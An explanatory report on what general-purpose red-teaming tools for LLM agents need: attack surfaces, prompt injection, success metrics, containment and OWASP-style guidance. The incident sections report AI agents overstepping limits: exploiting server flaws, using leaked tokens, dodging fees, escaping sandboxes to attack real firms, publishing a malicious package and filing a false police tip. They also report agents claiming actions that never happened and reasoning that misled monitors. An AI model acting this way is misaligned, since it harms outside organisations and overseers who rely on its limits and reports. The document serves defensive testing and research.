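# Design requirements for general-purpose red-teaming tools for LLM agents

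## What an agent is and how a red-teaming tool tests one

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools and reading what they return. The same kind of model powers chatbots, but an agent can book a flight, edit a file or move money, while a chatbot can only write about doing so. Red teaming means attacking a system in a controlled setting to find its flaws. For AI, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines it as a structured, often adversarial, testing effort to find vulnerabilities and unforeseen behavior. A red-teaming tool for agents is software that runs such attacks and measures how often they work.

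A general-purpose red-teaming tool has to work with different kinds of agents. Some control a web browser, some call tools directly, and some keep notes from one week to the next. The tool also has to work when a company replaces an agent's model but changes nothing else.

### The parts of an agent

The owner of a small firm might use an assistant that reads their email and can send money from their account. The owner asks it to pay this month's electricity bill, which is in the inbox.

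The model backend is the language model that decides what to do next. By itself, it only turns text into text. The harness is the program around it that builds the model's prompts, runs the tool calls the model writes and stores its memory. Claude Code and OpenClaw are harnesses. An operator can often swap the backend and keep the harness, and the resulting agent may behave quite differently. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes evaluating an agent as evaluating the harness and the model working together.

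The assistant might have four tools: list the messages, read a message, look up a payee and send a payment. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented as an open standard for connecting AI systems to data. The mail service and the bank would each run an MCP server, and the assistant would connect to both. Under the protocol, a tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs it expects. The model reads the description and decides when to call the tool, so whoever writes the description is writing part of the model's input. The specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but it doesn't prescribe a particular interface. One harness may require the owner's approval before every payment, while another may never require it.

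A skill is a packaged set of instructions for one kind of task, such as paying invoices. In the Agent Skills format, it is a folder that sometimes includes scripts. The agent loads only the skill's name and description at startup, and reads the full instructions when a task seems to match the description.

An agent's memory can be short-term or long-term. For short-term memory, the harness feeds the result of each tool call back to the model as additional context, a loop that NIST treats as basic to how agents work. Long-term memory is whatever the harness keeps between sessions, such as the electricity company's account number. A false note saved there in March could still misdirect a payment in May.

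An agent's environment is everything it reads or changes, which here means the mailbox and the bank's ledger. To pay the bill, the model first calls a tool to list the messages, and the harness runs that call and returns the list. The model then opens the right message and calls the payment tool with an amount and an account number, which changes the ledger. After that change, the model writes to the owner that the bill is paid.

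### Why testing the words is not enough

A chatbot does harm through its replies, so testers count replies. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) defines attack success as the proportion of all probes that draw a failed response. For the payment assistant, this count leaves out the assistant's actions, which matter most. If the assistant sends $900 to a stranger and then writes a polite refusal, the reply looks safe even though the money is gone.

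An agent can refuse a request in words while attempting the forbidden action through a tool call. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found that all six models they tested sometimes did this. The models were among the leading ones at the time and included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the models simulated tools and scored the final text and the attempted tool calls separately. In one pharmaceutical scenario, the model cited data protection rules but called tools to query and export the protected data in the same interaction. There were still 219 such cases when the models' standing instructions included a safety reminder.

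In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched harmful requests, once in plain chat and again with tools available. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. Some of the difference between chat and tool use may come from wording, since the versions with tools mentioned specific tools. The lowest figure belongs to Command R 7B, but this is more because the model rarely used tools than because it was careful. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

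The order of events also matters. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* that agents on two common harnesses, OpenAI Agents SDK and Google ADK, frequently carried out a harmful action and then refused. They suspect this happens because the agents tend to issue several tool calls in one batch. An agent can also report an action that never happened. In Anthropic's example, an agent says a flight is booked when the airline's database may hold no reservation.

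### Attacks and threat models

An email from a stranger can steer the assistant because a language model receives instructions and data as one run of text. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants text in what the agent reads, and the agent treats it as an instruction. NIST compares the underlying flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs text as a command when it should treat it as data.

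In an indirect attack, the user is honest and a third party plants the content, for example in an email or on a web page. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls this agent hijacking. In a direct attack, the user is the attacker. For example, a bookkeeper with access to the firm's assistant might try to talk it into paying a private account. The type of attack affects who is harmed, since the victim of an indirect attack is often the person who gave the agent its task. An attacker can also combine the two.

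Each place where an attacker's content can reach the agent is an attack surface. For the payment assistant, these are incoming mail, tool descriptions, skills, and stored memory. Which of them a test should use depends on the threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they can see and change, and what they want. In one threat model for the assistant, the attacker is an outsider who wants money and can send email but cannot read the mailbox or alter a tool. In another, the attacker is the publisher of a skill that the owner has installed, and has quite different powers.

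*DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal et al., 2025) reduces the threat model to a configuration with three fields: the component open to attack, the attack to use on it, and the condition that counts as success. In its simulated customer service example, a malicious user seeking a refund succeeded 2.7% of the time, while a malicious product catalog designed to extract the user's personal details succeeded 39.1% of the time. The two cases differ in attack and goal as well as in the attacker's position, so the gap does not isolate the effect of position, but it does show that a success rate is hard to interpret without a threat model.

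### One test, from start to finish

A red-teaming tool needs six parts: a connection to the target agent, an environment, an attack generator, points where content can enter, a judge and a log. Chen and colleagues built a platform with all six. A test of the payment assistant on such a platform would run roughly as follows.

The tester connects the assistant to simulated services instead of the real ones. Chen and colleagues do this over MCP. Their copies of services such as Gmail and PayPal have the same tool names, descriptions and input formats as the originals. An agent that supports MCP can connect to them, and its actions cannot reach a real bank. The environment behind the tools is, in this case, a mailbox of ordinary messages, including an $84 electricity bill, and an account holding $5,000. The red-teaming tool saves this starting state so that every attempt can start from it.

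The attack generator receives a goal, here a payment to an account the attacker controls, and writes content meant to achieve it. In DTap the generator is an agent with a library of attack strategies and a memory of earlier successes and failures. Under the outsider threat model the inbox is the only permitted entry point, so the tool delivers the content as an email from an unknown sender. Other threat models would allow other entry points, or several at once. In one attack that Chen and colleagues describe, an email, a chat message and a calendar note each carried an item that looked harmless on its own, but together the items led the agent to change a stored contact and then pay that contact.

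The tool now gives the assistant the honest request, which is to pay the electricity bill. Suppose the assistant opens both the bill and the planted email, and pays $84 to the utility and $900 to the attacker. It truthfully reports to the owner that the bill is paid.

The judge ignores the report and queries the ledger. It finds a transfer to the attacker's account, so the attack succeeded, and the $84, so the owner's task succeeded too. In *AgentDojo*, an earlier framework with its own simulated bank, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prefer coded checks like this to a second language model acting as judge, because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

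The log records every prompt, tool call and result in order, along with the settings and the final state. It is most useful when an attack fails, because it can show why. The attack needs a more visible channel if the assistant never opened the planted email, or a better disguise if it read the email and declined. In DTap, a separate judge reads the log to tell such cases apart before the generator tries again. Chen and colleagues allowed up to ten of these rounds when preparing their published attacks.

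### Attack success and ordinary success

If the tool repeats the test on 100 attacked tasks and the attacker's payment goes through in 20 of them, the attack success rate (ASR) is 20%. If the same assistant then completes 80 of 100 ordinary tasks with nothing planted in them, its benign task success is 80%. The two figures come from separate runs and add up to 100% only by coincidence.

Debenedetti and colleagues report a third figure, utility under attack, which is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent does the user's job without any adversarial side effect. If 65 of the 100 attacked runs end that way, then in another 15 the attacker got no money but the assistant still didn't do the user's job, perhaps leaving the bill unpaid.

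An assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate needs to be reported with the success rate on ordinary tasks, measured with no attack present. Boisvert and colleagues found a less extreme case when they gave a retail agent running on GPT-4o a guardrail, a second model that watches for attacks and aborts the task when it detects one. Attack success fell from 34.8% to 2.0%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 51.3% to 15.9%.

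An average success rate also doesn't show what the attacks achieve. CAISI measured a mean success rate of 57% over five attacker goals, but one of the goals was to send an innocuous email and another was to download and run a malicious script. Some papers count attempts and others count tasks, so two published rates may not be comparable.

### Benchmarks, frameworks and kinds of evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests, while a framework is a set of parts for building tests. A fixed set allows fair comparison between agents but cannot adapt to new defenses or new kinds of attack. DoomArena adds attacks to test environments that other people have built, and Boisvert and colleagues state that it is not a benchmark. AgentDojo came with 97 user tasks and 629 security tests, so people can run it as a benchmark, but its designers meant it to grow. CAISI later extended it with attacker goals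 such as mass theft of a user's files. DTap offers both a platform for generating attacks and a fixed set of 6,682 tasks, 2,806 of which involve no attack.

The nine requirements for a general-purpose tool rest on several kinds of evidence that are not interchangeable. Incident reports show that a route to harm exists in a product people use, but not how often attacks succeed, because nobody counts the ones that failed. Published guidance records what practitioners and standards bodies think a tool should do, which is useful for deciding scope but weak proof. An existing framework shows that a feature is feasible if it implements that feature.

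Controlled experiments can go further because researchers can change one thing and hold the rest constant. *OpenART* (2026), for instance, tested 15 agents on each of five models, which makes it possible to separate the influence of the harness from that of the model. Competitions add human ingenuity. In the public contest described in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models and broke every model at least once. This is strong evidence that a determined attacker will find some way in, but much weaker evidence of how often ordinary users would be harmed. Studies of measurement examine whether the success rates are reliable, for example whether the judge was right and whether a second run gives the same number. Assessments of existing tools show which features testers can get today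 and which they would still have to build.

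## What incidents with deployed agents show that tests must include

In published incident reports, some agents did harm because an outsider had planted content for them to read, while others did harm trying to finish a task, with no attacker involved. Several of the most serious cases happened during safety tests, so the reports are evidence about both what a red-teaming tool should test and how to run it safely.

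### Attacks through email, documents and web pages

In 2025 the security firm Aim Labs showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak its user's private data. In the attack, known as EchoLeak, Copilot took in the email as part of its work, and the user didn't have to do anything (Dingeto and Leeney, *AgentRedBench*, 2026). To find a flaw like this, a tester could put a made-up secret in a dummy mailbox, deliver the hostile email, and look for the secret in everything the assistant sends out, not just its replies.

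A year earlier, at the Black Hat security conference, the researcher Michael Bargury had attacked Copilot through a document. Copilot's retrieval tools passed the poisoned text to the model, and the attack sent login credentials out of a company's account. Dingeto and Leeney see a general pattern in such cases, in which hostile content enters when the agent reads from one service and the harm happens when it writes to another. A tool that tests each connected service separately would miss this. The test needs a document store and an outgoing channel in the same environment, and it has to plant the document in the store, where the agent may or may not retrieve it, instead of pasting the text into the prompt.

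Claude's ordinary chat product had a related weakness in July 2026. The chat remembers a user's past conversations and can fetch web pages. A hostile page can instruct the model to send private data to the attacker inside the next web address it requests. Anthropic had tried to prevent this by letting the fetch tool open only addresses that the user had typed or that the companion search tool had returned. Simon Willison (2026) reported that Ayush Paul had found a hole in this defense and tricked Claude into leaking remembered data. A test for this weakness has to fill the agent's memory with invented personal facts before the attack, because a vulnerable agent with an empty memory has nothing to leak and looks safe. The test also has to log every address the agent requests.

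The attackers in these three cases were researchers, so the cases do not show that criminals have used the same routes. None of the cases involved a malicious skill, a misleading tool description or a false memory, so a red-teaming tool built only around them would not test those attack surfaces.

### Harm without an attacker

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unrequested actions on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four categories: using a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a token or a fee that protected data, and using URL shorteners to evade a fetch tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to U.S. federal, state or local agencies.

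In the case that drew the most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, which had a form for tips. The model submitted a tip saying that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description of a perpetrator. Its instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic found the submission on September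 28, ten weeks after the model sent it.

In the other cases, the model usually met an obstacle and worked around it. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, so it found a flawed script on the university's server and used it to run commands there. Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind the map. While working on a researcher's statistics project, the same model took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee.

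Anthropic calls most of this behavior "persistence", meaning that when the model can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. The police tip fits the "persistence" label less well because nothing was blocking the model. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's view that Claude seems to have been producing example content without intending to mislead anyone.

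None of these cases involved hostile text, so a red-teaming tool that only plants hostile text would have missed them all. NIST's definition of red teaming includes unforeseen behavior, and a tool can test for it by blocking the honest route to a goal and leaving an improper one open. For the payment assistant, the tool could disable the payee lookup and leave a colleague's password in a readable file. The judge would then check the access log to see whether the assistant used the password or told the owner it was stuck. The police case calls for a different test. The agent gets an ordinary browsing task on a copy of a site where submitting a form would have real consequences, and the judge checks what the copy received.

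### When the tests reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. Each model was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it must break into a machine and retrieve hidden data. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the environments.

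In one exercise, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, so it found and attacked the real one in four runs, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's leaked credentials to get further into its systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

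These tests were unusually risky because the models had instructions to attack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on released products. The incidents are good evidence of what a test environment has to withstand, but we can infer little from them about what an office assistant would do.

The incidents also show why a judge should look at actions and their effects. Based on Claude's written reasoning, the July report said that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the simulation. Anthropic withdrew this interpretation in a fuller assessment in September, concluding that the models had reasoned in a biased way and explained away strong evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic also tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. These would have missed the PyPI incident because they accepted the model's argument that everything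 was simulated, whereas such an argument doesn't affect a log of network connections.

Anthropic reached its September conclusions partly by restarting the models from chosen points in the saved transcripts and changing the evidence they saw. This experiment required a complete record of every step. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 mostly carried on when the signs of a real network became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The two models had done similar things for different reasons, so a fix that works for one might not work for the other.

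### Why incidents do not give a rate

Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July search involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. In August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on its own capture-the-flag test of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five. The rates differ by a factor of thousands because AISI tested one model with internet access deliberately switched on, while Anthropic searched across many tests and counted only unauthorized access to real systems. Neither rate measures how often a deployed agent would do such things for an ordinary user.

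Rijo notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) that the October report does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected.

Findings also depend on which transcripts researchers search and what they search for. Anthropic's July search missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, and so missed a fourth break-in, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. It had looked for serious break-ins first, and found the milder cases in the October report only after it began looking for those too.

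Victims can't be relied on to detect incidents. The two organizations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions, and the Philadelphia police learned of the false tip from Anthropic. Companies also differ in what they disclose. Bot Mutiny cites a report in The Verge that Google's Gemini had guessed its way into three real companies' websites during a test in May, and that Google said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal approached it. A developer that publishes many incidents may simply be searching harder and disclosing more than its competitors. Incident counts are therefore a poor way to rank agents or to decide which attack surfaces deserve the most tests.

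### Containing a test

Containment means that nothing an agent does during a test can reach real systems or people. After the July incidents, Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks organizations that run cybersecurity tests on its models with reduced safeguards to use a hardened sandbox by default, meaning an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The only permitted outside connection is to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. Anthropic also asks testers to check this configuration before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. The reason for the escape test is that OpenAI's models got out of an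 environment that was supposed to be sealed.

A general-purpose tool should block all outgoing traffic except to a short list of addresses, and supply copies of whatever the agent needs, such as the simulated mail and payment services in DTap. On a closed network, a fictional company that shares a real company's name is harmless, because the name leads only to the copy. While trying to publish its package, Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a phone number and tried to use credentials for online payment services. The tool should therefore also supply dummy accounts, with play money and passwords that don't work outside the test.

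Closed copies also let testers restore the starting state, for example by resetting a copied database in seconds. Outside a closed copy, nobody can recall a package that 15 strangers' computers have already run.

Anthropic also recommends writing the limits of the exercise into the prompt as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than as a claim about the environment, which may turn out to be false. This is sensible for a cybersecurity exercise, but it is a problem for a tool meant to test an agent as its owner runs it, because the added warning changes the agent slightly and may make it more careful. The network controls must therefore work without the warning.

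Anthropic's new classifier blocks an escape attempt before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A red-teaming tool that blocks attempts this way should record each one as a finding. Otherwise, its most dangerous runs will look like runs in which the agent never tried to escape.

An agent also needs a way to give up. In the fourth break-in, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic advises testers to confirm that each exercise can be solved, because agents often look for other ways to complete it when a target is offline. Tests of persistence deliberately use exercises that can't be solved, so they need the tightest containment.

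### What containment costs in realism

After the October findings, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It moved some public evaluations offline and stopped running others. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

A closed copy, however, contains only the hazards its designers thought of. Haiku 4.5 found the homicide tip form because it was visiting random pages on the live web, and few designers would have thought to build one. Anthropic's testing before release had a similar gap, since it had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was simulated or real and had no permitted solution.

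An agent may also behave differently if it believes its environment is simulated. Anthropic rebuilt the PyPI scenario as a simulation. In it, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. On a real network, they might have stopped, or they might have convinced themselves that it was simulated too, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic is cautious about how far the result applies to the real world.

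Some testers are looking for an option between unrestricted internet access and none. Anthropic will consider internet access for particular outside evaluations if it can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted limits. AISI is building controls over when agents can go online and monitoring meant to block malicious activity as it happens, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

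An agent that can read live pages but not submit anything can still send data out, as the Claude chat leak shows, by putting the data in the address of a page it asks to read. The use of URL shorteners in the October report shows that a simple filter on addresses may not prevent this. A safer option is to save a large and varied sample of real pages in advance and serve them inside the closed network. The agent then encounters some of the web's oddities, but a saved page cannot respond to a form or a login as the real site would unless someone builds that part as well.

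## What published guidance says a tool must do

Incident reports cover only the failures that somebody noticed and disclosed. Standards bodies and practitioner groups try to be more complete by listing what a test of an agent should include. Much of this guidance comes from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that supports open, community-run projects on software security. OWASP writes mainly for people who buy or carry out tests, so turning its advice into requirements for a tool takes some interpretation.

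### What OWASP tells buyers to look for

OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, published in February 2026, is a guide for companies choosing a red-teaming service or product. It separates simple systems, such as chatbots and assistants that look up internal documents, from advanced ones, such as agents that call tools, systems built on MCP and groups of cooperating agents. The payment assistant would count as advanced.

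According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, OWASP expects vendors testing simple systems to be able to run long adversarial conversations and attack the document lookup. For advanced systems, vendors should also be able to test for manipulated tool definitions, poisoned memory, contamination between agents, and tricks that get an ordinary user's agent to call an administrator's tools.

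Good signs in a vendor include reproducible attacks over several turns, custom tests that reveal new problems, and human confirmation of serious findings. A vendor should also be able to test systems that store context between sessions. Bad signs are a stock library of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) sold as original work, promises of one-click testing or complete coverage, and tests that check only the model's text output.

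OWASP also asks for metrics that a buyer can check, such as how often an agent makes an unsafe tool call, and warns against scores from vendors that don't explain how they calculate severity.

The German testing firm usd (2026) considers the division into simple and advanced systems too coarse, because even a basic chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions. The Claude chat leak, which relied on a chatbot's memory and web access, supports this objection. A general-purpose tool should therefore choose its tests based on what an agent can read, remember and change.

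### Twelve kinds of threat

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (Huang, 2025) has the most detailed instructions. The alliance, an industry body, produced it with the OWASP AI Exchange, an AI security project, and about 50 people contributed to or reviewed it. The guide is mainly for experienced security testers and groups threats into 12 categories.

| Threat category | What a tester tries to find out |
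|---|---|
| Authorization and control hijacking | Can an outsider command the agent, or can the agent keep permissions it needed only briefly? |
| Checker out of the loop | Do the people or programs supervising the agent get a warning in time to step in? |
| Critical system interaction | Will the agent send unsafe commands to machinery, devices or infrastructure? |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | Can an attacker change what the agent is trying to do? |
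| Hallucination exploitation | Do invented facts lead to bad decisions or spread into later tasks? |
| Impact chain and blast radius | How far does the damage spread from one compromised agent? |
| Knowledge base poisoning | Does false material in training data or reference documents change the agent's decisions? |
| Memory and context manipulation | Do planted memories persist, and does data leak between sessions? |
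| Multi-agent exploitation | Can one agent deceive or impersonate another? |
| Resource and service exhaustion | Can an attacker use up computing power, memory or paid quotas? |
| Supply chain and dependency attacks | Can tampered code or a compromised outside service affect the agent? |
| Untraceability | Can investigators trace every action to an agent and a responsible person? |

The memory tests require a tool to preserve the agent's memory between sessions. In one test, the tester enters sensitive information during a session and tries to retrieve it in another. In a second, the tester splits a forbidden operation into steps and spreads them over several sessions to see whether the agent connects them.

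A tool that plants hostile content and inspects the result could cover goal manipulation, poisoned documents and false memories fairly well. Other categories concern the organization around the agent. For example, the tool could create a situation that should raise an alarm, but it would need a connection to the company's alert system to check whether anyone received the warning. Tests on industrial machinery need a different kind of simulation. It would be unreasonable to expect one tool to cover all 12 categories, and Huang notes that some of the tests are emerging practices or depend on tools still in development.

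The guide leaves threat modeling to a separate framework, but a tool's designer can't set it aside as easily, because any tool makes some attacks easy to test and others impossible. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from Georgetown University's CSET, gives the example of a bank that hires a red team. Lockpicks help the team test the building's locks, but they could give the team away if it is trying to talk its way past employees. Similarly, a tool that can only send email can represent the outsider who wants money from the payment assistant, but not the publisher of a malicious skill.

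### A list of risks and a full procedure

OWASP also publishes a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. According to Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and technical writers developed it, and it came out on December 9, 2025. The first entry is goal hijacking, in which malicious content changes the agent's goal. Another is rogue agents, which act outside their assigned limits. The list gives testers common labels for their findings, but it is not a test plan. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* presents the list's basis in real incidents as a strength, though it also means the list may leave out risks that don't appear in incident reports.

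OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on October 20, gives testers a procedure with eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the phases in July, when the draft was open for public comment.

In a test of the payment assistant, the testers would first agree on what they may attack. They might then identify the model it runs on from the way it refuses requests, and map every place where outside content can enter. After the first successful attack, they would check whether the effect lasts into later sessions, for instance through a false note in the assistant's memory. They would then determine how much money or data an attacker could reach, and report the result so that others can reproduce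 it. Finally, they would turn the successful attack into a regression test that runs whenever the company changes the assistant.

A tool can do much of the work in the middle phases. People still have to decide what is in scope and which flaws to fix first, though the tool's records should help them.

### Advice from governments

Government bodies have published less on attacking agents. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, issued a best-practice document on evaluations in July that excludes red teaming and agent evaluations from its scope. For agents, it refers readers to other sources, including NIST AI 800-2. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI opened a draft of NIST AI 800-2 for comment until March 31, 2026. The draft aims to make benchmark results valid, transparent and reproducible, which is relevant to a red-teaming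 tool but covers only part of what such a tool must do.

In January 2026, CAISI (2026) asked the public for examples and recommendations on securing agents. In April, NIST (2026) still listed measuring and evaluating agents as a research topic.

CAISI drew more specific advice from its own hijacking experiments and, unlike most guidance, supports it with data. It recommends that evaluators keep extending shared frameworks, develop attacks for the particular system, report results for each attacker goal, and try each attack more than once. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the mean success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Attacks written for the particular model also did far better than the ones that came with AgentDojo.

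### Whole systems and their parts

OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and the OWASP AI Exchange all want testers to examine the whole agent, including its tools and memory. An earlier red-teaming guide, which OWASP (2025) announced in January 2025, was already meant to cover everything from weaknesses in the model to problems with system integration.

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends testing with the same model versions, prompts, tools, permissions and settings as the deployed system, and sending attacks through its normal interface so that its filters can act on them. To detect effects such as an unwanted email, it is usually better to check the system where the effect occurs than to scan the model's output.

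The OWASP AI Exchange also recommends testing some parts separately. If the payment assistant ignores a hostile email, the tester still doesn't know whether the bank's server would have blocked the payment had the model obeyed. To find out, the tester can send the forbidden payment request to the bank's simulated server without using the model. If the only rule against such payments is a sentence in the assistant's prompt, the server will accept the request. For an attack on document lookup, the tester first adds a document through the system's real import process and confirms that a search returns it, then tests whether the model acts on it.

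OWASP's vendor criteria are still too narrow, according to usd, because agents sit behind websites, apps and other services that have their own flaws. The OWASP AI Exchange likewise advises combining AI red teaming with ordinary security testing, since an MCP server can have a conventional flaw such as SQL injection. A red-teaming tool for agents doesn't have to replace existing security scanners, but its log should show whether the model, a filter or the permission system stopped an attack.

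### People and automation

Published guidance disagrees about human testers mostly in emphasis. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests pairing each attack with an automatic check where possible and leaving some harmful outputs for a model or a person to judge. OWASP's vendor criteria call for automatic regression tests and for people to verify severe findings.

usd thinks OWASP gives automated tools too much prominence and that creative attacks on agents still need experienced people. The firm sells that kind of expertise, but CAISI also values human attackers, particularly against models that have learned to resist known attacks. Huang, on the other hand, expects autonomous red-teaming agents to become useful, and DTap already uses an agent to generate its attacks. A general-purpose tool should therefore accept attacks from both people and programs, and give human reviewers enough of the record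 to confirm a serious finding.

### The nine requirements

The following requirements combine this guidance with features that so far come mainly from research.

1. Target access: the tool can test an unmodified agent, whatever its harness and model backend. The OWASP AI Exchange asks for tests on the deployed configuration, but the demand that one tool work across many harnesses and backends comes from research such as DTap and *OpenART*.

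2. Surface control: the tool can plant content on every attack surface the threat model allows, and on no other. The OWASP AI Exchange asks testers to try prompt injection on each external input, and to poison documents only through access that a real attacker could have.

3. State and reset: the environment keeps its state during a test, and the tool can restore it exactly afterwards. OWASP's vendor criteria and the Cloud Security Alliance guide ask for tests that carry over between sessions, while exact restoration comes from research frameworks.

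4. Adaptive attack: the tool revises its attacks in the light of what the agent did, within a stated budget. The Cloud Security Alliance guide and CAISI both call for adaptation, but the stated budget comes from research.

5. Outcome check: the tool judges success by what happened in the environment, not only by what the agent said. OWASP's vendor criteria and the OWASP AI Exchange both support this.

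6. Utility measure: the tool measures ordinary task performance beside attack success. This requirement comes from research papers, chiefly those on AgentDojo and DoomArena.

7. Containment: nothing done during a test can reach real systems or people. OWASP's vendor criteria ask for a sandbox for destructive tool calls, and the Cloud Security Alliance guide for protected test environments, but the 2026 incidents justify the stricter wording here.

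8. Replayable record: the tool logs versions, settings and every step so that a tester can run a finding again. OWASP's vendor criteria ask for logs that allow exact replay of an attack, and OWASP's manual emphasizes reproducible findings.

9. Coverage report: the tool states what it tested, how thoroughly, and what it left out. The OWASP AI Exchange asks testers to set minimum coverage in advance and report the gaps.

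The sixth requirement has the weakest support in the guidance. The Cloud Security Alliance guide mentions that AgentDojo measures whether an agent remains useful, but only in a description of available tools. The OWASP AI Exchange asks testers to confirm that security controls work normally before attacking them, and treats checks of ordinary performance as a separate kind of testing. That division may suit a security department, but security tests alone would not show how much a defense like DoomArena's guardrail reduces an agent's usefulness.

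The eighth requirement also needs care, because a live agent may respond differently even when a tool replays the recorded steps of an attack exactly. The OWASP AI Exchange therefore asks for the attack's success rate as well as the steps to reproduce it.

### Who wrote the guidance

The documents agree on many points, but they are not independent. The OWASP AI Exchange helped produce the Cloud Security Alliance guide and, in its own testing chapter, recommends it as the main method for red-teaming agents. Their agreement is therefore closer to the view of one professional community than to several separate confirmations.

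Companies that sell security products also took part. The Cloud Security Alliance guide began as an internal project at DistributedApps.ai. Its list of useful tools includes a Microsoft product, and its opening pages promote Microsoft as one of the alliance's "Premier AI Safety Ambassadors". NeuralTrust sells security for agents, and the appendix to OWASP's manual features the company's own attack technique. In September, OWASP (2026) announced new industry sponsors and an expanded directory of AI security products that includes a red-teaming category.

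Vendors see many agents fail, so their experience is valuable, and OWASP's list of warning signs would reflect badly on some of them. But vendors also profit when guidance calls for broader and more frequent testing, so the Cloud Security Alliance's recommendation to make red teaming continuous deserves more skepticism than the advice to check the ledger after a payment.

The guidance records what experienced people agree on, not a measured benefit. Researchers could measure the benefit by giving the guidance to some testers but not others, then comparing the flaws each group finds in the same agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) tries the methods from the alliance's guide with PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming toolkit, but it assesses the toolkit and not the guide.

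## How existing frameworks connect attacks to many kinds of agent

A red-teaming tool has to put hostile content where an agent will read it and then find out what the agent did. How it does this depends on the agent, because a web agent reads web pages, a tool-calling agent reads the results its tools return, and a coding agent reads files.

To handle these differences, AgentDojo provides its own environment for the agent, DoomArena adds attacks to environments that others have built, DTap copies real services, and OpenART defines a scenario once and adapts it to each agent. All four run, which shows that the designs are feasible but not that they find more failures.

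### AgentDojo: everything in one place

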